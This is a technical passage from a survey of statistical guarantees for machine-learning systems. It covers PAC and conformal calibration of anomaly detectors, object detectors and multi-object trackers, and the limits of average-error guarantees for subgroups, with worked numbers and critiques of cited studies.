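The guarantee still holds if the developer overstates π, as long as normal cases are at least as likely as mixture cases to score below any given cut-off. Most reasonable detectors meet this condition. In the example above, assuming a share of 11% would give an estimated miss rate of 17.7% instead of 10%. The algorithm would then choose a lower cut-off, which is safe but raises more false alarms. If the developer assumed 9%, the estimate would be 0.6%, and the algorithm would raise the cut-off and miss more anomalies than the developer permitted.

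The data can't supply the upper bound on the share of anomalies. In the example, an assumed share of 8% is ruled out because it makes the estimated miss rate negative. Shares of 11% or even 50% remain possible, because some anomalies may score exactly like normal cases. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) explain in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that any share above the true one is consistent with the same two distributions. Many estimators therefore look for the smallest share that fits the data, which is unsafe here if the true share is larger. An upper bound has to come from domain knowledge, earlier data or an inspected sample.

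### Experiments with held-out categories

In their first 2018 experiments, which used simulated data, Liu and colleagues set q to 2% and added no margin for sampling error. The target was to catch 98% of anomalies. When 1% of the mixture was anomalous, the detector caught 71.0% on average with 100 cases in each sample and 93.2% with 10,000. A mixture of 100 cases then contains only one anomaly on average, so the shortfall at that size is unsurprising. When half of the mixture was anomalous, the detector caught 97.9% on average with 10,000 cases.

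The theorem requires much more data than the method needed. In that last setting, 95 of 100 runs achieved a detection rate that the theorem would guarantee only with about 451,000 cases in each sample, 45 times as many as the runs used.

In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues treated some classes in standard datasets as anomalies and set q to 5%. Detection rates were close to 95% on the datasets with the largest samples. False positive rates on the six non-image datasets ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the data and the anomaly share. The method does not limit this rate in advance, though a larger sample lets the developer estimate it with confidence afterwards. Overstating π by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 points, but raised the false positive rate by as much as 24.6 points.

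The guarantee still holds if anomalies become more or less common after calibration, because the miss rate is the fraction of anomalies that the detector misses. It no longer holds if the kinds of anomaly change. For example, if a new species reaches the river next year, the mixture used for calibration has no data on it, so the subtraction gives no information about its scores.

### Training a detector on unlabelled data

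Scott and Blanchard use the same two samples for a different purpose. They keep the limit on false alarms and train the detector to miss as few anomalies as possible, by treating the clean sample as one class and the unlabelled sample as the other. This works because of a relation between likelihood ratios. If h denotes the probability density of each kind of input, then

h_mixture(x) / h_normal(x) = (1 − π) + π h_anomaly(x) / h_normal(x)

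The left side rises whenever the ratio of anomalies to normal cases rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. The best detector for separating normal cases from the mixture is therefore also the best for separating them from anomalies. The developer only needs to know that π is above zero.

Unlabelled data can reveal anomalies that fall where normal inputs are common. A single anomaly there looks normal, but many make the unlabelled data denser in that region than normal cases alone would. On *splice*, a dataset where the classes overlap heavily, a detector trained only on normal data ranked a random anomaly above a random normal case 42% of the time, worse than guessing. With unlabelled data, half of it anomalous, this rose to 95%. On *banana*, where the classes were well separated, it rose only from 92% to 93%.

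Scott and Blanchard bound how far the trained detector's miss rate can exceed that of the best detector in the chosen family. The best one may still miss most anomalies, so this bound does not replace the absolute limit that Liu and colleagues obtain from a known π. The excess miss rate also scales with 1/π, so a small share of anomalies is a problem here too.

### Anomalies hidden in the calibration data

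Both methods assume a clean normal sample, but a bank's record of legitimate transactions may well contain some undetected fraud. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse the effect on the marginal guarantee. With n₀ normal cases and n₁ unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set, they show that the false positive rate is at most

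ε − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − ε − s)

where s is the expected share of the unnoticed anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. Contamination makes the test conservative when s is below 1 − ε, which means that more than a share ε of these anomalies score above the threshold. Almost any useful detector achieves this unless the anomalies are unusually well disguised.

With 970 normal cases, 30 anomalies and ε = 2%, the threshold falls among the anomalies if all 30 score above every normal case. The false positive rate then drops to about 0.1%, but the detector misses roughly a third of similar future anomalies.

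If all 30 instead score below every normal case, the false positive rate rises only to about 2.06%. Setting s to its maximum of 1 in the formula gives a limit of ε(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n counts all the calibration cases, so 3% contamination can raise the rate by only about 3% of its value. This assumes that the normal cases remain a random sample, which may not hold under deliberate poisoning, because an attacker may remove the highest-scoring ones.

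Cleaning the data by deleting the highest-scoring cases can do more harm, because it also removes unusual normal cases and so lowers the threshold too far. Bashari and colleagues propose having an expert label the highest-scoring cases and deleting only the confirmed anomalies. They prove that the false positive rate then stays below or close to ε if the sample contains many normal cases and the expert labels no more than about εn of the sample's n cases.

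They tested this on six image datasets with a target of 1% and 50 labels. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False positive rate, 1% contaminated | False positive rate, 5% contaminated | Anomalies caught relative to no cleaning, 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Delete confirmed anomalies | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
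| Perfectly clean set | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest scores caught the most anomalies, but only because the false positive rate rose to more than three times the target. A detector calibrated only on the normal cases among 50 randomly chosen, labelled ones never raised an alarm, because with at most 50 calibration cases the p-value can't fall below about 2%, and the cut-off was 1%.

### Whether detection of new classes is learnable

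Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs from classes that were absent from training. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a PAC guarantee for this task is possible. A problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, performs nearly as well as the best available detector with high probability. They find a condition that every learnable case must satisfy and use it to prove that in several settings no algorithm can succeed.

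The 20 intervals show how such a failure can arise. For each interval, there is a detector that catches every anomaly at a 5% false positive rate, but the training data are identical in all 20 cases, so no algorithm can tell which detector to return. Fang and colleagues offer theoretical support for several existing methods and add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. For example, the intervals would not be a counterexample if new classes never overlapped the known ones.

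Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that earlier theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every problem considered, from non-uniform learnability, where the necessary size can vary between problems. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. The weaker requirement has a drawback for certification, because a developer cannot tell whether a sample is large enough if the necessary size depends on unknown properties of the problem.

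### Certifying a detector against an unseen kind of anomaly

If a kind of anomaly has never appeared in any sample, the limit on false alarms still holds, but guaranteeing a miss rate below 100% for that kind requires a further assumption. For example, the developer might assume that the new kind scores at least as high as a kind already sampled. The miss rate certified for the known kind then applies to the new one too, but the developer cannot test this assumption with calibration data.

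Once the new kind begins to arrive, unlabelled data can show that something has changed. Suppose that a detector has a certified false positive rate of at most 5% and flags 120 of the next 1,000 independent inputs. The Clopper-Pearson bound puts the true share of flagged inputs at 10.3% or more. If f is the false positive rate and g the share flagged, the inequality that Scott and Blanchard use for their lower bound on π is

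π ≥ (g − f) / (1 − f)

At least 5.6% of the new inputs are therefore anomalous. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so this conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence, provided that the normal cases still come from the calibration distribution. The result does not identify the anomalies or give an upper bound on how many the detector missed. Tests for drift in a whole data stream develop the same idea.

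A developer who has seen many kinds of anomaly can make a stronger claim by treating the kind as the unit of sampling, as with hospitals and drives. With one random example from each of 59 independently sampled kinds, the binomial rule limits the miss rate to 5% at δ = 5% for a random example of a random new kind. This assumes that the new kind comes from the same population of kinds as the 59, which is plausible for insect species in one river system. An attacker who designs an input to evade the detector breaks that assumption, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a PAC-style guarantee on detection makes no sense in such settings.

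## Guarantees for object detection and tracking

A classifier gives one answer for each image, but an object detector must find an unknown number of objects, name the class of each and draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. A tracker must also recognise the same object from one video frame to the next. In *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, Li, Park and colleagues (2022) calibrate each of these steps with the binomial rule and add up the permitted errors.

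### Three prediction sets in one detector

The method uses Faster R-CNN, a detector with separate parts for separate tasks. Each part gets its own prediction set.

1. The proposal part suggests regions that may contain an object and scores them. Its set keeps every region above a threshold, and it fails on an object if no region it keeps matches that object.
2. The presence part estimates how likely a region is to contain a given class, such as "person". Its set can contain "present", "absent" or both, and it fails if it omits the correct answer.
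3. The location part gives a probability distribution over exact boxes. Its set contains every sufficiently likely box, and it fails if the true box is not among them.

The detector returns every combination these sets allow, so it can miss an object only if at least one part fails on it. If the parts fail on at most 30, 10 and 60 of every 1,000 objects, the detector misses at most 100, and fewer if more than one part fails on some objects. This union bound holds whether or not the failures are related.

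The values of δ add in the same way, as with PAC-Wrap's two thresholds, even if the three calibrations share images.

### The error budget on COCO

Li and colleagues tested the detector on people and cars in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 2,476 images each for calibration and testing. They set ε to 3% for proposals, 1% for presence and 6% for location, and δ to a third of 0.001% for each part.

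Their theorems combine the parts in pairs. The first adds the proposal and presence levels to get 4%, the next adds the proposal and location levels to get 9%, and the last adds these two results to get 13%. This total counts the proposal errors twice, which a single union bound over the three parts would avoid.

| | Detector ε | Detector δ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct union bound | 10% | 0.001% |
| The paper's theorems | 13% | 0.0013% |
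| Declared limit | 20% | 0.001% |
| Measured error | 9.7% | – |

The measured error is less than half of the declared limit but only just below the 10% implied by the component levels. It is also 2.5 percentage points higher than the calibration should have produced. With 6,565 calibration objects for the proposal component and 6,033 for each of the other two, the binomial rule allows misses on about 2.1%, 0.5% and 4.7% of them, or 7.2% in total. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the test set contains a similar number of objects, unless misses cluster strongly within images.

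A likely cause is that Li and colleagues calibrated the presence and location parts on true boxes, as if the proposal part worked perfectly. In use, these parts receive the detector's proposals, which are less accurate. The paper also does not explain why the last two parts have 532 fewer calibration objects than the first. If those objects were hard cases that the detector had filtered out, the later thresholds would be too high.

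### What counts as finding an object

Li and colleagues count two boxes as a match if their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is above 0.25. A box with just over half the width and height of the true box around a pedestrian counts as a match if it lies inside the true box. So does a full-sized box shifted sideways by just under 60% of its width.

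The proofs then assume that the later parts do at least as well on such a proposal as on the true box. But a network may give "person" a much lower probability when its input shows only a pedestrian's legs than when it shows the whole body. A developer could avoid this assumption by setting the proposal threshold on half of the calibration images, then calibrating the later parts on the regions that the detector keeps in the other half.

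*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) supports stricter matching. Its method returns several candidate outlines of an object and succeeds if at least one overlaps the true outline closely enough. The paper reports 80% coverage at an IoU above 0.696 for fields and above 0.760 for cells, and 90% coverage at an IoU above 0.842 for vehicles.

The proposal part also limits the coverage that calibration can achieve. A classifier can return every label if necessary, but Faster R-CNN proposes only a finite number of regions, so some objects have no matching region even with the threshold at zero. If 2% of objects have no match, more calibration data cannot bring the detector's error below 2%.

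Any later step that discards boxes also needs a share of the error budget. For example, detectors usually apply non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box if it overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. For this reason, Li and colleagues count a missing presence score as zero. However, their tracker applies further score and overlap thresholds that they set by hand, and their theorems don't account for the objects that these thresholds remove.

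### Whole boxes and whole images

The union bound can be loose when errors tend to occur together. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, calibrated the four coordinates of each box separately, with a 10% error level for each. The bound guarantees at least 60% coverage for the whole box. Independent errors would give about 66%, but measured coverage was 75% on the driving dataset KITTI, 74% on BDD and 72% on CODA. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole box with the union bound would require an error level of 2.5% for each coordinate.

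These boxes had a fixed margin. Ries and colleagues also scaled the margin by the network's estimate of its uncertainty. This lowered coverage by two or three percentage points, but the boxes fitted the objects more closely. On KITTI, for example, the average IoU between the enlarged box and the true one rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. Their guarantee is marginal. Their samples are the detector's predictions, so an object with no predicted box does not count as an error. Li and colleagues include those objects through the proposal part.

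The guarantee also depends on whether each calibration case is an object or an image. Li and colleagues count objects, but objects in the same dark or crowded photograph tend to be missed together, so 6,565 objects from 2,476 images are not 6,565 independent cases. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, treat each image as one case and average the errors within it, so their guarantee applies to an average image rather than an average object.

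Their method first chooses how many boxes to keep, then how far to enlarge them and how many class labels to attach. It limits the average error on a new image, and this guarantee is marginal too. On COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing, they allowed 5% error for location and 5% for class. The measured joint error was 8.3% to 10.0% in the best configurations.

The cost depended on the definition of an error:

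- If the location error is the share of objects that do not fit entirely inside their boxes, the sides of the boxes had to grow by about 58% on average.
- If it is the average share of an object's area left outside, they had to grow by only about 6%.

The rule that pairs true objects with predicted boxes had an even larger effect. Under a rule based on a common overlap measure, the sides of the boxes grew by a factor of 29 on average, and each box carried 47 class labels. A rule that combined position and class reduced the growth factor to 1.4 and the number of labels to 8.7.

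None of these guarantees limits false detections. Andéol and colleagues kept about 19 to 26 boxes per image and explain that their method cannot control precision, the share of boxes that are correct. The calibration needs an error that moves in only one direction as the confidence threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of boxes, but it can raise or lower precision. Li and colleagues show photographs in which the prediction set marks people or cars where there are none, and they consider this acceptable in order to miss fewer pedestrians.

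### Linking detections between frames

To track objects through a video, Li and colleagues extend Tracktor, which is built on Faster R-CNN. They score each possible link between a box in one frame and a box in the next by the IoU of the two boxes, or zero if the classes differ. The prediction set keeps every link whose score reaches a threshold. Park and colleagues' earlier tracker followed only one object, so it did not need to match boxes to objects.

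Li and colleagues calibrated the link threshold on true boxes from six videos in MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos. They used the first half of each video for calibration and the second half for testing, although they describe the data in their test-error formula as the calibration part. They set ε to 0.5% and δ to 1%, and compared the calibrated threshold with keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring links.

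| Links kept | True links missed | False share of the links kept |
|---|---|---|
| PAC prediction set | 0.4% | 44.5% |
| Best one | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Best two | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Best three | 0.4% | 66.8% |
| Best four | 0.4% | 75.1% |
| Best five | 0.4% | 80.1% |

The paper's formula counts false links per object, but the published values match the fraction of links in the set that are false. For example, if a set of two links includes the true one 99.6% of the time, 50.2% of the links are false. If the values are fractions, the PAC sets contain about 1.8 links per object on average. They are slightly smaller than sets of two links and miss the true link no more often. Compared with keeping only the best link, they reduce misses by 0.8 percentage points, but nearly half of their links are false.

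The calibration and test halves share cameras, streets and often pedestrians, so these results apply only to the rest of the same six videos. If all the links in a video succeeded or failed together, the lowest error level that could be certified from six independent videos at δ = 1% would be about 54%.

### Adding detection errors to link errors

In use, the tracker links detected boxes. Li and colleagues state that its error is at most the detection level plus the link level, or 20% + 0.5% = 20.5%. Their proof excludes only links where the detector misses the object in both frames, but a link is lost if the detector misses the object in either frame. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in every fifth frame has an error of 20%, but it loses the links before and after each missed frame, which are two out of every five. The union bound must therefore count the detection level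 twice, which gives 2 × 20% + 0.5% = 40.5%.

Li and colleagues tested the combined system at three link levels, with the detection level fixed at 20%.

| Link ε | Limit stated in the paper | True links missed | False share of the links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.0% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 54.2% |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 2.3% | 73.8% |

All the measured errors are below the stated limits, but the link threshold did not work as intended. Lowering the link level from 1% to 0.1% reduced misses by 11.3 points. If the threshold for the 1% level had lost at most 1% of links, this change could have reduced misses by at most one point. That threshold therefore lost at least 11.3% of links on detected boxes.

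This is probably because true boxes move smoothly between frames while detected boxes change size and position more erratically, which lowers their overlap. The total stayed within the limit because the detector missed far fewer objects than the 20% it was allowed. Detection errors account for at most the 2.3% of links still missing in the last row. If the same detection sets had been certified at an error level of 3%, the paper's theorem would have given a limit of 4% for the first row, less than a third of the measured error of 13.6%.

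### From one link to a whole track

Even a correct limit on link errors does little to guarantee that the tracker follows a person from entry to exit. At 20.5% per transition, the union bound on the chance of losing at least one link reaches 102.5% after five transitions, or a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second. A bound above 100% is uninformative. With the corrected level of 40.5%, the bound exceeds 100% after three transitions. Even at the 0.5% level for links between true boxes, it stays below 100% for fewer than 200 transitions, or less than seven seconds.

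The union bound is a worst case, and the link error rate does not determine how close a tracker comes to it. For example, a tracker with a 0.5% link error rate over 1,000 tracks of 300 links each loses 1,500 links. It could lose five people completely and follow the other 995 perfectly, or the lost links could be spread out so that all 1,000 tracks are broken.

A single link error can also leave an object with the wrong identity for many frames. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) reports that, in one of the six MOT17 videos, an earlier version of its tracker labelled the same pedestrian as 59 in frame 276, 48 in frame 288 and 64 in frame 360. If those two changes were the only errors, the link error over the 84 transitions was 2.4%, but the pedestrian had lost the original identity for most of that time. *FC-Track* (2026) notes that the number of identity switches does not show how long each error lasts,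 so it also reports the errors' average and median duration and the share that exceed a fixed length.

Prediction sets also make whole tracks ambiguous. With 1.8 links per object at each step, the number of possible paths can exceed 300 after ten transitions, although many pass through the same boxes. The true path may be among them, but a car still has to select one to act on.

### One score for a whole trajectory

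One way to guarantee coverage of a whole trajectory is to divide the permitted error ε among its steps. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes this for forecasts of k time steps, giving each step an error level of ε/k. The method treats each complete series as one case, so the series must be exchangeable, but the steps within a series need not be.

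A tracker's link error rate must be at most 0.017% to limit the chance of losing one or more links over 300 transitions to 5%. Certifying this rate at δ = 5% takes about 18,000 independent links.

The alternative is to give the trajectory a single score, equal to its worst error at any time:

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

Here r₁ to r_T are the errors at each step. Every error is within a threshold exactly when R is, so one calibration covers the whole trajectory without a union bound. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both versions for estimates of a moving system's state. Its guarantees are marginal and require exchangeable trajectories. If the trajectories are independent, the binomial rule turns the single-score version into a PAC guarantee, as it does for whole drives. This requires only 59 trajectories, whereas dividing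 the allowed error among the steps requires about 18,000 links.

When a method takes the maximum of several errors, they must be on comparable scales, or the largest kind will set the margin for all the others. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, forecast the positions of other road users for use in planning. They divide each error by a constant for that time, forecast distance and road user before taking the maximum. Poorly chosen constants make the regions larger but do not invalidate the guarantee. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) describes two ways to combine the direction and size of an instrument's movement, which have different units. One divides ε between them, and the other is a correction that uses the worse of their ranks.

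*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies scores for whole missions to several robots that track a moving target together. Its method kept mission-level coverage above 90% for both classes of robot. Coverage was substantially lower with a fixed margin or without the robustness correction. A version that calibrated each robot separately had smaller uncertainty regions, but its coverage for ground vehicles briefly fell below the target coverage.

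For the links in MOT17, the corresponding score would be the lowest link score along a track. This standard is demanding because one missed detection gives the whole track a score of zero. If the detector misses more than 5% of pedestrians for at least one frame each, only a threshold of zero can satisfy a 5% limit, and the prediction set must then keep every possible link. A developer could instead define a failure as an identity error that lasts longer than, say, half a second. The binomial rule would still apply if each track had one score for that failure, and the threshold would no longer depend on isolated missed frames. Tracks from one video are not independent, so the 59 tracks should come from separate recordings.

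A trajectory score also has to account for objects that the system never predicted. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) fixes a list of objects and times in advance and gives a calibration case an infinite score if any required prediction is missing. If too many cases have infinite scores, the threshold becomes infinite and the predicted region for each object is the entire plane. The guarantee remains valid, but the robot can't treat any location as safe. The guarantee applies only to the listed objects at the listed times, so it does not limit where an object may be between those times.

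## Low average error and high error in subgroups

The guarantees for classifiers, detectors and trackers all limit an average over a whole population of cases. Suppose that one group of patients supplies 4% of all tissue images. The classifier misses the true type in every one of their images and in 1% of the others. Its miscoverage is

4% × 100% + 96% × 1% = 4.96%

so it satisfies a 5% limit, although its prediction sets are wrong for every patient in the group.

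A group that makes up a share w of all cases can have an error rate as high as ε/w, or 100% if w is no larger than ε. With ε at 5%, a group with 10% of the cases can have an error rate of 50%. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with calling this a 5% error rate. A PAC guarantee does not prevent this because it still averages over test cases, as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes of such results.

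### Hard cases use up the permitted errors

Calibration excludes the true answers with the lowest scores, which come mostly from the cases that are hardest for the model. The permitted errors are therefore concentrated in those cases rather than spread at random.

Suppose the true types of the 4% group always score lower than everyone else's. Then about 40 of 1,000 calibration images come from the group, and these have the lowest scores. With ε and δ at 5%, the binomial rule sets the threshold at the 39th lowest score. The classifier then misses 93% of the group's images on average, and all of them in about 41% of calibrations. More calibration data makes this worse. With 10,000 images, the average miscoverage over all images rises to about 4.6%, and the classifier misses the entire group after almost every calibration.

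A network tends to give low scores where it had few training examples or where the input is unclear, such as a rare tumour or a pedestrian half hidden by rain. Errors in these cases are often the most harmful. Suppose 4% of driving takes place at night in rain but accounts for 40% of dangerous situations. A detector that always fails in these conditions can meet a 5% limit on average error and still fail in at least 40% of dangerous situations.

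Vovk's spam experiment shows a milder version. With a single threshold set for a 5% error rate, the actual error rate over the eight splits averaged 9.1% for spam and 3.6% for ordinary email. It averaged 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many.

The gap can be much larger when the data also change after calibration. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a classifier for 65 kinds of object on clip art and tested it on photographs. The target was 90% coverage, and the classifier reached 98.1% overall but only 19.2% in the worst class.

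### Why no method covers every individual input

A guarantee for every input would rule out subgroups with high error, but Vovk proved that no distribution-free method can give such a guarantee and still produce useful prediction sets. The proof relies on changes to the population that a sample is too small to reveal.

1. Choose a region of inputs so small that a random case falls in it with a probability of one in a million. If exact inputs never repeat, such regions exist. The chance that any of 1,000 labelled cases falls in the region is at most 0.1%.
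2. Imagine a second population that is identical except that every input in this region has the same label, say "muscle".
3. The guarantee must hold for the second population too, so the method must include "muscle" for almost every input in the region with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. Samples from the two populations differ only if a case falls in the region. In the original population, the method must therefore include "muscle" for these inputs with probability at least 1 − ε − 0.1%.

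The argument works for every label, and we can make the 0.1% as small as we like by choosing a smaller region. Each of the nine tissue types must therefore appear in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. At a 90% target, the set must contain at least 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 types on average. A method that ignores the image can match this minimum by returning all nine types 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

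A PAC guarantee for every input would also fail. If coverage at an input is at least 1 − ε in all but a fraction δ of calibrations, its average over calibrations is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ), and the same argument applies. With ε and δ both at 5%, the sets would again contain at least 8.1 types on average.

### Restricting the guarantee to certain groups

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that limits the error rate to 5% in every group with at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. A simple way to achieve this is to lower the overall error level to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall in a single group with 10% of the population, that group's error rate is then at most 5%.

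For prediction intervals, provably no distribution-free method does essentially better than the simple solution of requiring 99.5% coverage overall. When inputs never repeat, we cannot tell from the sample whether errors belong to particular inputs or occur by chance. If they belong to particular inputs, some group making up 10% of inputs contains them all. A PAC version of the simple solution needs only 598 calibration cases at δ = 5%, but its prediction sets may be too large to use because they must reach 99.5% coverage.

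Most of these groups are arbitrary collections of dissimilar people, which don't matter to a patient who wants to know how reliable the prediction is for similar patients. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider a family of groups fixed in advance. For each patient, their method finds every group in the family that contains the patient and has at least a chosen size, calibrates on each, and uses the widest of the resulting intervals. This gives a marginal guarantee for every group in the family of at least that size.

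Whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. If each patient has d measurements and a group consists of all patients within some distance of a given point, the VC dimension is d + 1. With ten measurements it is 11, and a large sample can give nearly the best intervals of this form.

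The same definition of similarity fails for raw images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the inputs vary continuously and there are fewer than about 75,000 cases, a guarantee under exchangeability for all groups defined this way is as demanding as one for arbitrary groups. A developer would have to define similarity by a few meaningful features instead.

### A separate threshold for each group

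In the simplest approach, the developer divides the cases into groups that do not overlap and calibrates each group on its own cases. This works directly when the input shows the group, such as the hospital or camera a case came from. When the groups are classes, the true class of a new case is unknown, so each candidate label gets its own threshold. The prediction set includes "muscle", for example, if the score for muscle reaches the muscle threshold. PAC-Wrap does this with two classes, normal cases and anomalies.

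With class-wise thresholds, Vovk's average error rates were 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. The share of messages that received both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Class-wise thresholds also remain valid if only the class frequencies change after calibration.

Groups can also overlap. A 70-year-old woman at a particular hospital belongs to groups defined by sex, age and hospital. If the classifier uses the lowest of the three thresholds, each group keeps its guarantee, because lowering a threshold never adds misses.

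Most of a group's permitted errors still fall on its hardest cases. For example, a threshold for all spam does not limit the error on image-only spam. If the developer finds this problem in the calibration data and defines a new group to fix it, that group needs fresh data because its definition depends on the scores.

### The number of labelled cases needed

At ε = δ = 5%, each group needs at least 59 independent cases. A developer with 20 groups could collect 59 from each, or 1,180 in total. But each group's threshold would then have a 4.8% chance of giving an error rate above 5%, so the chance that at least one group exceeds that limit is about 63%.

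The developer can limit the error in all 20 groups at once by applying the same union bound as for a choice among 20 models. Calibrating each group at δ/20 takes at least 117 cases per group, or 2,340 in total. The table gives the minimum for other numbers of equally sized groups.

| Groups | Cases per group | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 20 | 117 | 2,340 |
| 100 | 149 | 14,900 |
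| 1,000 | 194 | 194,000 |

The number of cases needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the total is large mostly because every group needs its own sample. For 20 groups, lowering ε to 1% raises the minimum to 597 cases per group, or 11,940 in total.

As with a single group, the minimum sample makes the sets larger than necessary. The average error in a group is only 0.85% with 117 cases per group. With 1,000 cases per group, the rule permits 31 misses and the average error rises to 3.2%, but 20 groups require 20,000 labels.

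Using overlapping groups can reduce the number of cases needed. Two sexes, five age bands and ten hospitals produce 100 combinations, which need 14,900 cases. Treating each sex, age band and hospital as its own group gives 17 overlapping groups, which need 114 cases each. Each case counts towards three groups, so 1,140 cases are enough if the hospitals are equally represented and the other groups are reasonably balanced. The guarantee then covers each sex, age band and hospital, but not combinations such as women at one hospital.

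A random sample must be large to include enough cases from a rare group. A developer must label about 13,500 cases to have a 95% chance of obtaining at least 117 from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Han and colleagues simulated this problem with 345 classes, each needing 91 labels. They drew 31,395 labels at random, exactly enough if divided equally among the classes. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, 59% of the classes on average had too few labels for a usable threshold.

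Pooling data from several groups can help, but it may not be enough for the rarest groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, attributes poor coverage in high-risk groups to rarity and to heavy tails, meaning that very large prediction errors are relatively common. In the audit, combining pooling with group-specific calibration restored the target coverage except in the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, and in some rare intersections of groups. With 19 cases, the binomial rule at δ = 5% cannot certify an error level below about 15%, even for a single group.

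### An audit of sixty classes

Han and colleagues measured how much a joint guarantee enlarges the sets, using NTU-60, a dataset of 60 human actions. They collected labelled cases from people who were not in the training data, and required at most 10% error in every class at once, with δ at 5%. They compared this PAC audit with ordinary class-wise conformal prediction, which gives only a marginal guarantee for each class.

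Their budgets of 79, 99 and 149 labelled cases are for each of the 60 classes, so the totals are 60 times as large. The two rules determine the numbers of permitted misses in the table.

| Cases per class | Total cases | Misses permitted, ordinary | Misses permitted, PAC | Size of PAC sets relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 4,740 | 7 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 99 | 5,940 | 9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 149 | 8,940 | 14 | 3 | 2.3 |

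The PAC sets are so much larger because they are allowed fewer misses. Ordinary calibration has an average error of 10% in each class at all three budgets. The audit's average error is 1.3%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so it must include many labels that ordinary calibration leaves out.

Part of this sample requirement comes from a second guarantee, which limits how far coverage can exceed its target. Han and colleagues reserve half of δ for this limit, so they divide δ by 120 instead of 60. The audit therefore needs 74 cases per class before every threshold is usable, compared with 68 for a guarantee of coverage alone.

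On held-out data, every class reached 90% coverage in 91%, 81% and 78% of the audits at the three budgets. These figures are below the guaranteed 95% but don't contradict it, because the smallest class had only about 107 test cases, and with 60 coverage measurements, chance can easily push one below 90%. Larger budgets make this more likely because they bring the true coverage closer to 90%. In simulations where Han and colleagues knew the true coverage, the joint guarantee held in all 360 settings.

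They also prove that a more efficient method would not remove the need for these labels. With a fixed number of labels for each class, any method that keeps every class's coverage between its target and a small margin above it needs a number of labels per class that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed.

### Bounds without named groups

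A developer who cannot name the groups can still limit how many inputs have poor coverage. Colombo's Markov bound gives a coverage of at least 1 − ε/s for all but a share s of inputs. It assumes only that the average coverage is at least 1 − ε, and it does not contradict Vovk's result because it guarantees nothing when s is ε or less. Colombo derives another bound from Cantelli's inequality, using the variance V of coverage across inputs. For all but a share s of inputs, coverage is at least

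1 − ε − √( V(1 − s) / s )

For a single calibration set, the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ if the data are i.i.d. and the PAC error level replaces ε.

Without further information, V could be as large as ε(1 − ε), and at that value the Cantelli bound is never better than the Markov bound for any s above ε. The Cantelli bound helps only if coverage varies little between inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Colombo estimated V at about 0.007 with ε at 5%. If this estimate is correct, at least 90% of images have a coverage of 70% or more, while the Markov bound guarantees a coverage of only 50% for the same share of images.

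V is hard to establish because nobody can observe the coverage at a single image. Each image appears once, and its set either contains the true label or does not. Colombo estimates the coverage from the share of similar images whose sets contain their labels. The theorem requires a limit on the error of this estimate at every input, and Colombo acknowledges that no finite sample can guarantee one without further assumptions. In the experiments, Colombo assumes the error is zero.

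The result is very sensitive to that assumption. An estimation error of one percentage point adds 0.02 to V in the bound, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 70% to 46%, less than the Markov bound guarantees. Even with perfect estimates of coverage, sampling error in V means that the theorem needs about 69,000 evaluation images to improve on the Markov bound in this example with 95% confidence.

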